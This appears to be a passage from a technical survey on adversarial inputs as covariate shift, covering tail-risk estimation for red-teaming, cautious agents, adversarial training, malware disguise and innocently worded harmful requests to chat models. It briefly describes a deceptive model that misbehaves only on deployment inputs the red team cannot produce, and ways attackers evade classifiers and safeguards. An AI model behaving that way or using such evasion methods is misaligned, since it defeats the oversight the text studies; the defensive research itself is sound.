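All these tests look for individual inputs that cause a failure. A red team, a group that attacks a model to test it, may find none even if rare failures exist. Suppose a team draws a million independent inputs and sees no failure. The true failure rate could still be three in a million, since the team would then have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. A model with that failure rate would fail about 3,000 times in a billion such inputs.

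The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to treat the red team as a distribution D over inputs. Any method of producing inputs has some probability of producing a dangerous one, even if it has not done so yet. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and let C be a detector that gives 1 for a catastrophic output and 0 otherwise. The aim is to estimate

Pr_D[ C(M(x)) = 1 ]

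from the structure of the network, without having to find a catastrophic input. For example, the detector might give 1 only when 20 features of the output are all unusually large. If each is large for 1% of inputs and they are independent, the probability is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. No amount of sampling could measure such a number. But the estimate depends heavily on independence: if the 20 features always occurred together, the probability would be 1%.

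One simple method follows the distribution through the network layer by layer:

1. Describe the inputs by a normal distribution with a certain mean and covariance.
2. Compute the mean and covariance after the next layer, and replace the true distribution there with a normal one that matches them.
3. Repeat this up to the detector's output, and read off the estimated probability of a catastrophe.

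If a catastrophe required a final activation more than six standard deviations above its mean, its estimated probability would be about one in a billion. A developer could choose the input distribution that maximizes this estimate and then train the model to reduce it. This would be adversarial training on distributions instead of individual inputs.

The approximation can be very inaccurate because it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the second layer computes the same property again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. A method that treats the two answers as independent coin flips would give a 50% probability of a match.

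In the Alignment Research Center's experiments, these methods had not yet beaten importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution where failures are more common and corrects the result with density ratios, as importance weighting does. Computing failure probabilities accurately is NP-hard in general. The researchers hope only for estimates good enough to reveal a model that would deliberately cause harm under some conditions.

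Even a perfect estimate of the probability of a catastrophe applies only to the distribution D. If the estimate is 10⁻¹² and no input is more than 1,000 times as likely in deployment as under D, the probability of a catastrophe in deployment is at most one in a billion. This bound doesn't hold if deployment includes inputs that have zero probability under D.

The Alignment Research Center suggests making D broader by adding noise to the training inputs, or by using other AI systems to produce realistic dangerous inputs. Giving every possible input the same probability would make D as broad as possible and guarantee overlap, but it is of little use. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A prompt that made up 1% of deployment inputs would be 10⁴⁶⁸ times as common in deployment as under this uniform D.

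A deceptive model might also misbehave only on a particular input that it predicts will appear in deployment but that the red team cannot produce. No estimate based on the red team's distribution would then detect the danger. The proposed solution is to include in the estimate all the information the model has about its future inputs, but how to do this is an open problem.

### Acting cautiously in unfamiliar situations

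Another research agenda starts from the premise that models will face situations their training did not cover, and that the training data sometimes cannot determine the right action. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter has no evidence about whether breaking a vase matters. The aim is to train AI agents to notice such situations and then ask for help or choose a safe action, such as doing nothing, much as a selective classifier abstains.

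Unforeseen inputs can be difficult to notice. Tu Trinh, Benjamin Plaut and colleagues tested this with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always next to the right-hand wall during training. An agent could therefore learn to run to the wall instead of looking for the coin. When the coin was somewhere else, sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar inputs did worse than the simple rule of asking for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it. That rule would not help when the first wrong action does the damage.

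A language model's own probabilities might provide a warning. Using multiple-choice questions, Plaut, Khanh and Trinh found in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated* (2025) that pretrained models' probabilities match how often their answers are correct, but that this is no longer true after the models are further trained for chat. The chat models' probabilities still help to predict which answers are correct. A developer could therefore treat a low probability as a reason for caution, but could not assume that answers with a probability of 90% are correct nine times out of ten.

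Plaut, Hanlin Zhu, Stuart Russell and colleagues designed an algorithm that asks a mentor for help to avoid irreversible mistakes. They proved that, over time, its performance approaches the mentor's and the share of decisions on which it asks for help approaches zero. Without a mentor, similar guarantees require stronger assumptions and a safe action that is always available.

Agents based on language models tend to act even when doing so could cause harm. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) used the prompt to tell agents that they could quit, and that they should if they could not rule out negative consequences. Safety scores rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness scores fell by only 0.03.

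## Is an adversary's input a covariate shift?

Someone who disguises a malicious file to get it past a virus scanner changes the scanner's input, but the file remains malicious. This resembles covariate shift, in which p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. Some attacks fit this description and others don't. Even for attacks that fit, most methods for handling natural covariate shift fail, because they need information about the target distribution Q that an attacker can withhold or make out of date.

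### The argument for

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The right answer depends only on the input.
2. An attacker changes only which inputs arrive.
3. Therefore p(x) changes and p(y|x) does not, which is the definition of covariate shift.

Goldwasser and colleagues treat an attacker and a natural change, such as a new disease, as the same problem, in which test inputs are arbitrary and a fixed function f gives each input its correct label. They defend the assumption of a fixed f for filters that look for illegal pictures by noting that US law judges such a picture solely by the image itself. *Blessings and Curses of Covariate Shifts* (2022) also keeps the best possible rule fixed, in a game where the adversary may only move the distribution of inputs. The game measures that movement by Wasserstein distance, so the adversary can reach inputs outside the range of the training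 data.

Some papers use "covariate shift" more loosely. *Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena et al., 2024) divides shifts into semantic shifts, where new classes appear, and covariate shifts, where the inputs change but the classes do not. It counts adversarial perturbations as covariate shifts, distinguished from the others by malicious intent and closer to the training data than changes of style are. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez et al., 2024) uses the same division. Under the formal definition, however, pictures of a new animal can also be a covariate shift, as long as their correct label was always "none of the known classes".

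*Random Spiking and Systematic Evaluation of Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Ge, Chau and colleagues, 2018) calls adversarial examples a clear case of covariate shift because attackers add new examples to the test distribution. This shows that p(x) changes, but covariate shift also requires p(y|x) to stay the same, which the argument does not show.

### Attacks as the worst case of a shift

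In a 2019 comment on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks argued more broadly that models rely on superficial patterns and fail when a shift disrupts them. A search for the worst shift, they argued, finds adversarial examples. In their view, non-robust features are a special case of this reliance on superficial patterns, which researchers on distribution shift already knew about. They concluded that the field should stop concentrating on tiny perturbations and test models under many kinds of change, because an attacker can find errors as long as a model fails under some shift.

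Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, support part of this with evidence that errors under attack and errors under random noise are the same phenomenon. A short calculation shows how the two can be connected. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat near some picture, at a distance d, and that every colour value receives Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, so the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong is

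Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable is below a given value. If the model gets 1% of the copies wrong, d is 2.33σ. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so the noise as a whole has a length of about √3,072 × σ, or 55σ. An attacker who heads straight for the boundary therefore needs a change only 4% as large as the noise. To double the attacker's distance, a developer would have to reduce the error rate under noise from 1% to about two in a million.

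The calculation does not extend to every kind of shift. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training improves accuracy under noise and blur but reduces it under fog. A small-ε attack is the worst case only within a small set of shifts that does not include fog.

In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that models should withstand a much broader range of changes than small bounded perturbations, which are a tiny part of that range. They disagreed about what sensitivity to noise means. They wrote that most researchers had regarded it as a defect that better models would not have. If models are actually using patterns that predict the label, lower error on ordinary data gives no reason to expect the sensitivity to disappear. They did not dispute that an attack is a kind of shift, so the disagreement matters more for whether ordinary progress in machine learning will solve the problem.

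### Does the right answer depend only on the input?

Adversarial training relies on a related assumption, that an altered image has the same correct label as the original. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, showed that this assumption fails for handwritten digits within the limits researchers had set on the size of the alterations. They looked for changes that alter the digit itself rather than changes that fool the model.

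Their automated attack takes a picture of one digit and finds the most similar training picture of a different digit, after small rotations and movements. It then changes the first picture to resemble the second, within a limit on how much each pixel's brightness can change, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if more than 70% of human labellers agree on a new digit. With a limit of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded for 21% of pictures and changes made by hand succeeded for 26%. With a limit of 0.4, the automated attack succeeded for 37% and changes made by hand for 88%.

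Tramèr and colleagues gave the pictures with the 0.4 limit to a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of ordinary test pictures, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. The model agreed with people on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee still held, and the model kept its original answer for pictures that people now read as another digit.

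A smaller ε would avoid these errors but leave the model open to larger changes that do not alter the digit. Both problems arise because pixel distance between images does not match human judgement. In one example from Tramèr and colleagues, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple takes an ℓ2 change of 19, but after random noise of the same size the image still shows a goldfinch.

A better measure of distance would always put two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as classification, because a program with the measure and one labelled example of each class could classify any new picture correctly by choosing the nearest example.

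Whether these attacks refute the first premise depends on which label counts as correct. If it is the label people would give the altered picture, a 3 that has been turned into a 5 has the label 5, as an identical picture would without an attack, so p(y|x) has not changed. If it is the label of the original, which adversarial training uses, the same picture has the label 5 if somebody wrote it that way and 3 if an attacker made it from a 3. In that case p(y|x) has changed, and the attack is not a covariate shift. The identity between adversarial training and DRO over a Wasserstein ball also uses the original label. Adversarial training therefore prepares a model for covariate shifts only if ε is small enough for the two labels to agree.

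An attack can also alter a photograph so much that people no longer classify it correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a CIFAR-10 network with 73.71% robust accuracy, a record at the time, and reports that people also failed to classify many of the attacked pictures that the network got wrong. Some of the remaining error therefore comes from pictures that no longer have a clear right answer, so a perfect score on the standard test may be neither possible nor desirable.

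The first premise can also fail when the right answer depends on something not in the input, such as the sender's intentions. Then p(y|x) is an average over the possible intentions, and an attacker can change that average without changing x.

### A target distribution that reacts to the model

An attacker's inputs, unlike natural changes such as fog, depend on the classifier, so Q is a function of the model's weights θ. Each time a developer retrains the model, the attacker can look for inputs that the new version gets wrong and send those. Ge and colleagues describe this as a new covariate shift after every round, with the defender always responding to the previous one.

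Suppose a developer can train three versions of a classifier. The first errs on 2% of day pictures and 20% of night pictures, the second on 20% and 2%, and the third on 9% of both. The developer deploys the first version, and an attacker sends only night pictures. The developer estimates the new mixture, reweights the training data and deploys the second version. The attacker then switches to day pictures, and the error is 20% again. This can continue indefinitely, even though the developer solves each covariate shift problem correctly. DRO over all mixtures would choose the third version, whose error is 9% whatever the attacker sends. If the change to night pictures were natural and permanent, reweighting would be the better choice, with an error of 2%.

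An attacker may not need access to the deployed model. Ge and colleagues tested an attacker who knew only how the defender trained the model and on what kind of data. The attacker trained 16 similar models, designed pictures to fool eight of them at once, and kept those that also fooled at least five of seven others. This worked considerably better than designing pictures against just one of these models. Ge and colleagues conclude that only a model that makes no errors under any covariate shift would be safe, and that a realistic defence can only make mistakes rarer and harder to find.

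An attacker who reacts to the model also violates the assumption that examples are independent, because the attacker can use the model's answer to one input to choose the next. Goodfellow (2019) points out in *A Research Agenda* that theory usually assumes examples are both independent and identically distributed, and that most research on attacks relaxes only the assumption of identical distribution. Covariate shift does the same, because it replaces P with Q but still describes one input at a time.

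### Where adversarial inputs lie

Weighting also requires overlap between the training and test distributions, and many adversarial inputs lie where the training distribution has almost no probability. *PixelDefend* (2017) used a generative model to estimate how probable a picture is under the training distribution, and found that changes of only 3% systematically lowered this estimate. The paper suggests that this covariate shift could explain why one altered picture often fools several networks, since networks that share training data were trained on few or no examples from the same regions.

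An input's low probability might also reveal an attack, but Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner got past all ten methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples, in a study cited by Goldwasser and colleagues. Attackers can also imitate normal data. Goodfellow notes that with enough data and computation, fake media could in theory follow the same distribution as real media, leaving a detector no better than chance.

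Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, give a geometric account of why adversarial inputs are so easy to find. They measured the region of input space that a network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat". Starting from random noise, they changed a picture step by step until the network gave "cat" a probability above 90%, and repeated this to collect a large sample. They then computed how many dimensions the sample fills. If the variances along its main directions are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, the effective number of dimensions is

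(sum of the λ's)² / (sum of the squared λ's)

which is the formula for effective sample size with variances in place of weights. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the result was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real pictures of a single class it was about 10, and a second way of measuring dimension gave about 20.

A region with so many dimensions comes close to almost every picture. Salvatore and colleagues show this with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space of D dimensions, and colour values run from 0 to 1. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid includes the term

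(D − d) / 6

Each missing dimension adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. For D = 3,072, this term is 509 if d is 20 and 2 if d is 3,060. A second term accounts for the ellipsoid's limited size, and the total falls from about 500 for a few dimensions to about 50 for all 3,072. Similarly, a picture of a dog is likely to be very close to something the network classifies as a cat.

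If the account is right, more robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions, and Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern across 18 networks. But even the most robust networks had about 250 dimensions, compared with 10 for real pictures. Most pictures sampled from the regions looked like noise. A few from the most robust networks resembled a horse, a dog or a deer, and these came from the classes with the fewest dimensions. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, had regions just as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom". The correlation does not prove that reducing the number of dimensions would make a network robust, since adversarial training might separately reduce the dimensions and increase robustness.

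These noise-like pictures fit the formal definition of covariate shift, because their correct label was always "not a cat". But that label is hard to learn from examples. Splitting each dimension in half gives about a million cells in 20 dimensions and about 10⁹²¹ in 3,060 dimensions, so no collection of pictures could cover more than a tiny fraction of the larger space.

### Which methods survive an attacker

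According to *Adversarial Examples* (2018), some researchers had interpreted adversarial examples as covariate shift, but the common techniques for reducing its effects in deep networks did not help against adversarial examples. The table lists what the main methods require and what an attacker can do about each requirement.

| Method | What it requires | How an attacker can defeat it | What remains |
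|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | A fixed Q, overlap, and a sample from Q | Change Q after training, or send inputs that P cannot produce | Correction for the last Q that the developer observed |
| Feature alignment | A fixed Q, a sample from Q, and a small joint error | Change Q, or send inputs whose features match the wrong class | No guarantee |
| DRO with a bounded density ratio | Overlap and a known limit on the ratio | Send one input far more often than the limit allows | A bound for every Q within the limit |
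| Adversarial training | A threat model whose changes preserve the right answer | Make a change outside the threat model | Resistance within the threat model, even to an attacker who reacts |
| PQ learning | A fixed labelling rule from a known class, and a batch of test inputs | Cause many refusals by sending unpredictable inputs | A bound on the error rate for any test inputs |

Weighting and alignment fail because they prepare the model for one estimated Q. DRO and adversarial training prepare it for every distribution in a set, so an attacker gains nothing by seeing the model before choosing a distribution from that set. In practice, adversarial training doesn't guarantee this protection, because it estimates the worst change using attacks that may miss it.

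PQ learning also needs a sample from Q, but the attacker's test inputs can serve as that sample because the learner decides which inputs to refuse only after the attacker has chosen them.

The other methods need a sample from Q, which is harder to collect safely when the shift comes from an attacker than when it occurs naturally, because developers usually get examples of an attack by being attacked. The attacker also decides what the sample contains, and can send harmless inputs while the developer collects data and hostile ones later.

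### Does "distribution shift" explain anything?

A critic might reply that it hardly matters whether attacks count as shifts, because the term covers every failure after deployment and so explains none of them. This objection came up in a discussion of AI risk. Dewey's *My understanding of the alignment problem* describes "high-level distribution shift" as one of two main ways capable models could cause serious harm. In such a shift, the basic workings of the world stay the same, so the model remains competent, but its wider situation changes and it behaves in ways nobody intended. For example, it might commit fraud once it can get away with it.

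A commenter whom Dewey addresses as Richard objected that everything shifts all the time, "so the concept doesn't narrow things down". He argued that if a model caused no catastrophes in training, any later catastrophe is a distribution shift by definition. He compared this to blaming the harm humans do on their no longer living where they evolved, when the danger comes from how they think.

Dewey answers that the term does exclude some failures. A model may behave badly during training without its evaluators noticing, and this involves no shift. Richard also described a model that stays in one environment and becomes more intelligent until it discovers a harmful option. Dewey replied that either the evaluators cannot recognize the new behaviour as harmful, or the training did not include the situations where it occurs. In his view, developers can infer little about a later version of a model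 from the good behaviour of an earlier one.

The objection is strong when the term is used loosely. Almost every photograph that a classifier receives in use differs from all of its training photographs, whether the classifier gets it right or wrong, so that difference cannot explain the errors. A claim of covariate shift is more specific, because it is false whenever p(y|x) changes. It can also be used, together with the error rates for day and night pictures, to predict how much the overall error will rise.

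Liu and colleagues, in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, likewise criticize earlier work for connecting distribution shift and safety only by informal analogy. They define each cause of shift mathematically and match it with particular methods. One cause, individual selection bias, has exactly the definition of covariate shift, and they match it with reweighting and DRO. They also relate this bias to data pruning, which looks for a small part of a dataset that can replace the whole in training. In both problems, a model trained on one distribution of inputs has to work on another.

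This answers the objection for natural changes but only partly for attacks. When the lighting changes, the shift comes first and the errors follow, whereas an attacker chooses Q to exploit errors the model already has. Calling the attack a distribution shift describes what the attacker did, but the model's existing errors and the attacker's ability to find them explain the damage.

### A slightly altered image

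When an attacker changes each colour value in a photograph by at most 8/255, the input distribution changes but people still see the same object. This is therefore a covariate shift, although Q depends on the model and overlaps poorly with the training distribution. The developer doesn't need a sample from Q because the threat model specifies which changes the attacker may make, so the developer can generate the altered pictures during training.

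Even here, robust accuracy may not measure the attacker's chances. Goodfellow points out that the standard test starts from randomly drawn pictures and lets the attacker choose only the change. This is realistic for an attacker who wears glasses with a printed pattern to fool a face recognition system at a guarded entrance. The attacker has only one face, and a failed attempt may lead to arrest. If the system works for 99% of faces, most attackers will fail.

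The test is less realistic if a group of attackers can buy the same system and try it in private. They can look for a member whose face works with some pair of glasses, and send that person. The error rate then measures how hard it is to find a suitable person, not how likely that person is to get in.

### Disguised malware

*Covariate Shift in Malware Classification*, a malware analyst's article in Towards Data Science, argues that new malware is a covariate shift if x contains every byte of a file. Whether the file is malicious then depends only on x, provided that the definition of malware is precise and fixed, and that x includes any other files the program needs. Borderline software, which analysts call grayware, does not meet the first condition.

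But classifiers usually work with a summary of the file, and the summary may leave out what matters. The article illustrates this with pictures of the digits 3 and 8 in which a box covers the part that distinguishes them. In training, 90 of 100 such pictures are 3s, so the best strategy is to always answer "3", which is right 90% of the time. In use, 8s are nine times as common as 3s, so the same strategy is right only 10% of the time.

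Only the complete pictures have undergone a covariate shift. For the covered pictures, p(y|x) has changed but p(x) has not, since they all look the same. Every density ratio is therefore 1, so importance weighting would leave the training data as it was. The developer also could not detect the change by monitoring the inputs.

Malware authors can cause such changes deliberately. Every Windows program starts with a header that describes the file, and some classifiers rely heavily on it. Attackers often use packers, tools that hide a program's code until it runs, and a custom packer can write almost anything in the header. A classifier may learn to recognize the packers in its training data and then miss a new one. If attackers copy the headers of legitimate programs, the probability that a file with such a header is malicious also rises.

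The article recommends features more closely related to what a program does, such as signs that somebody has obscured its contents. These are harder to extract without running the file. Frequent retraining also helps, but it cannot include files that attackers have not written yet. Labels often require expert work, and a random sample of scanned files would be mostly harmless.

### One mistake repeated many times

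When an attacker finds an input that the model gets wrong and sends it repeatedly, Q puts nearly all its probability on that input. The right answer to the input has not changed, so this fits the definition of covariate shift. Overlap may hold too, because the input can be an unaltered picture. But the density ratio is very large. If the picture made up one in a million inputs before the attack and makes up all of them now, the ratio is a million, and the DRO bound on error is useless unless the model erred on fewer than one in a million inputs before the attack.

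Goodfellow considers a classifier with 2% error and an attacker who may send 10,000 pictures. The attacker needs an average of 50 attempts to find a picture the classifier gets wrong, then sends that picture every time, which raises the error to 99.51%. To keep the error under attack at 5%, the classifier would need an error of about 0.01% on ordinary pictures. Adversarial training does not help, because it usually raises the error on ordinary pictures. Randomizing the answers helps only partly, because if the model is more likely to be wrong than right on even one input, the attacker can repeat that input and cause errors at least half the time.

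As a simple alternative, Goodfellow suggests that the model remember every input and refuse to answer repeats. This keeps the error at or below 2% in the example. An attacker could respond by adding a little noise to each copy, and the model would also refuse honest users who send duplicates, such as people checking the same email for spam. An attacker with a copy of the model could collect 10,000 different mistakes in advance and reach 100% error. Goodfellow offers the idea only to show that a model that changes while in use can do something that no fixed model can. The algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues can handle slightly altered copies if they form a large enough group, because it looks at the test inputs together.

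How much the attack matters depends on whether a single mistake is useful to the attacker. In Goodfellow's example, a detector of fake images is 99% accurate. Someone who wants to damage a political cause can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts, see which one passes, and distribute it widely. The fake would then be more credible than if there were no detector, because the detector classified it as real.

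### A harmful request worded innocently

Most people who ask a chat model which cleaning products are dangerous to mix want to avoid an accident. Let y be 1 if the sender intends to use the answer to hurt someone, and suppose this is true of one sender in 1,000. Then word spreads that this phrasing gets past the model's safeguards, and for every 1,000 people who would have asked anyway, another 1,000 ask with harmful intent. The probability that y is 1 rises from 0.1% to about 50%, although the text is identical.

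Here the first premise is false and the attack is not a covariate shift. It is not simply a label shift either, because people with harmful intent have become more common and have also changed how they write, so p(x|y) has changed too. No classifier that sees only this sentence can be right about the sender much more than half the time, even with more examples, better weights or adversarial training. PQ learning offers no guarantee either, because no fixed function of the text gives the correct label.

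A developer can partly restore the premise by adding more information to x, such as the rest of the conversation or the account's earlier requests. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier does some of this by reading the response together with the prompt, but the same question and answer may still serve either purpose.

The other option is to redefine the label. Let y be 1 if a written policy forbids answering the text, whoever sent it. The label then depends only on the input, so a surge of innocently worded requests is a covariate shift. But a model can follow the policy perfectly and still help people who intend harm. If the developer responds by forbidding the question, the same text gets a new label, which is a concept shift. The people who wanted to avoid an accident then no longer get an answer.
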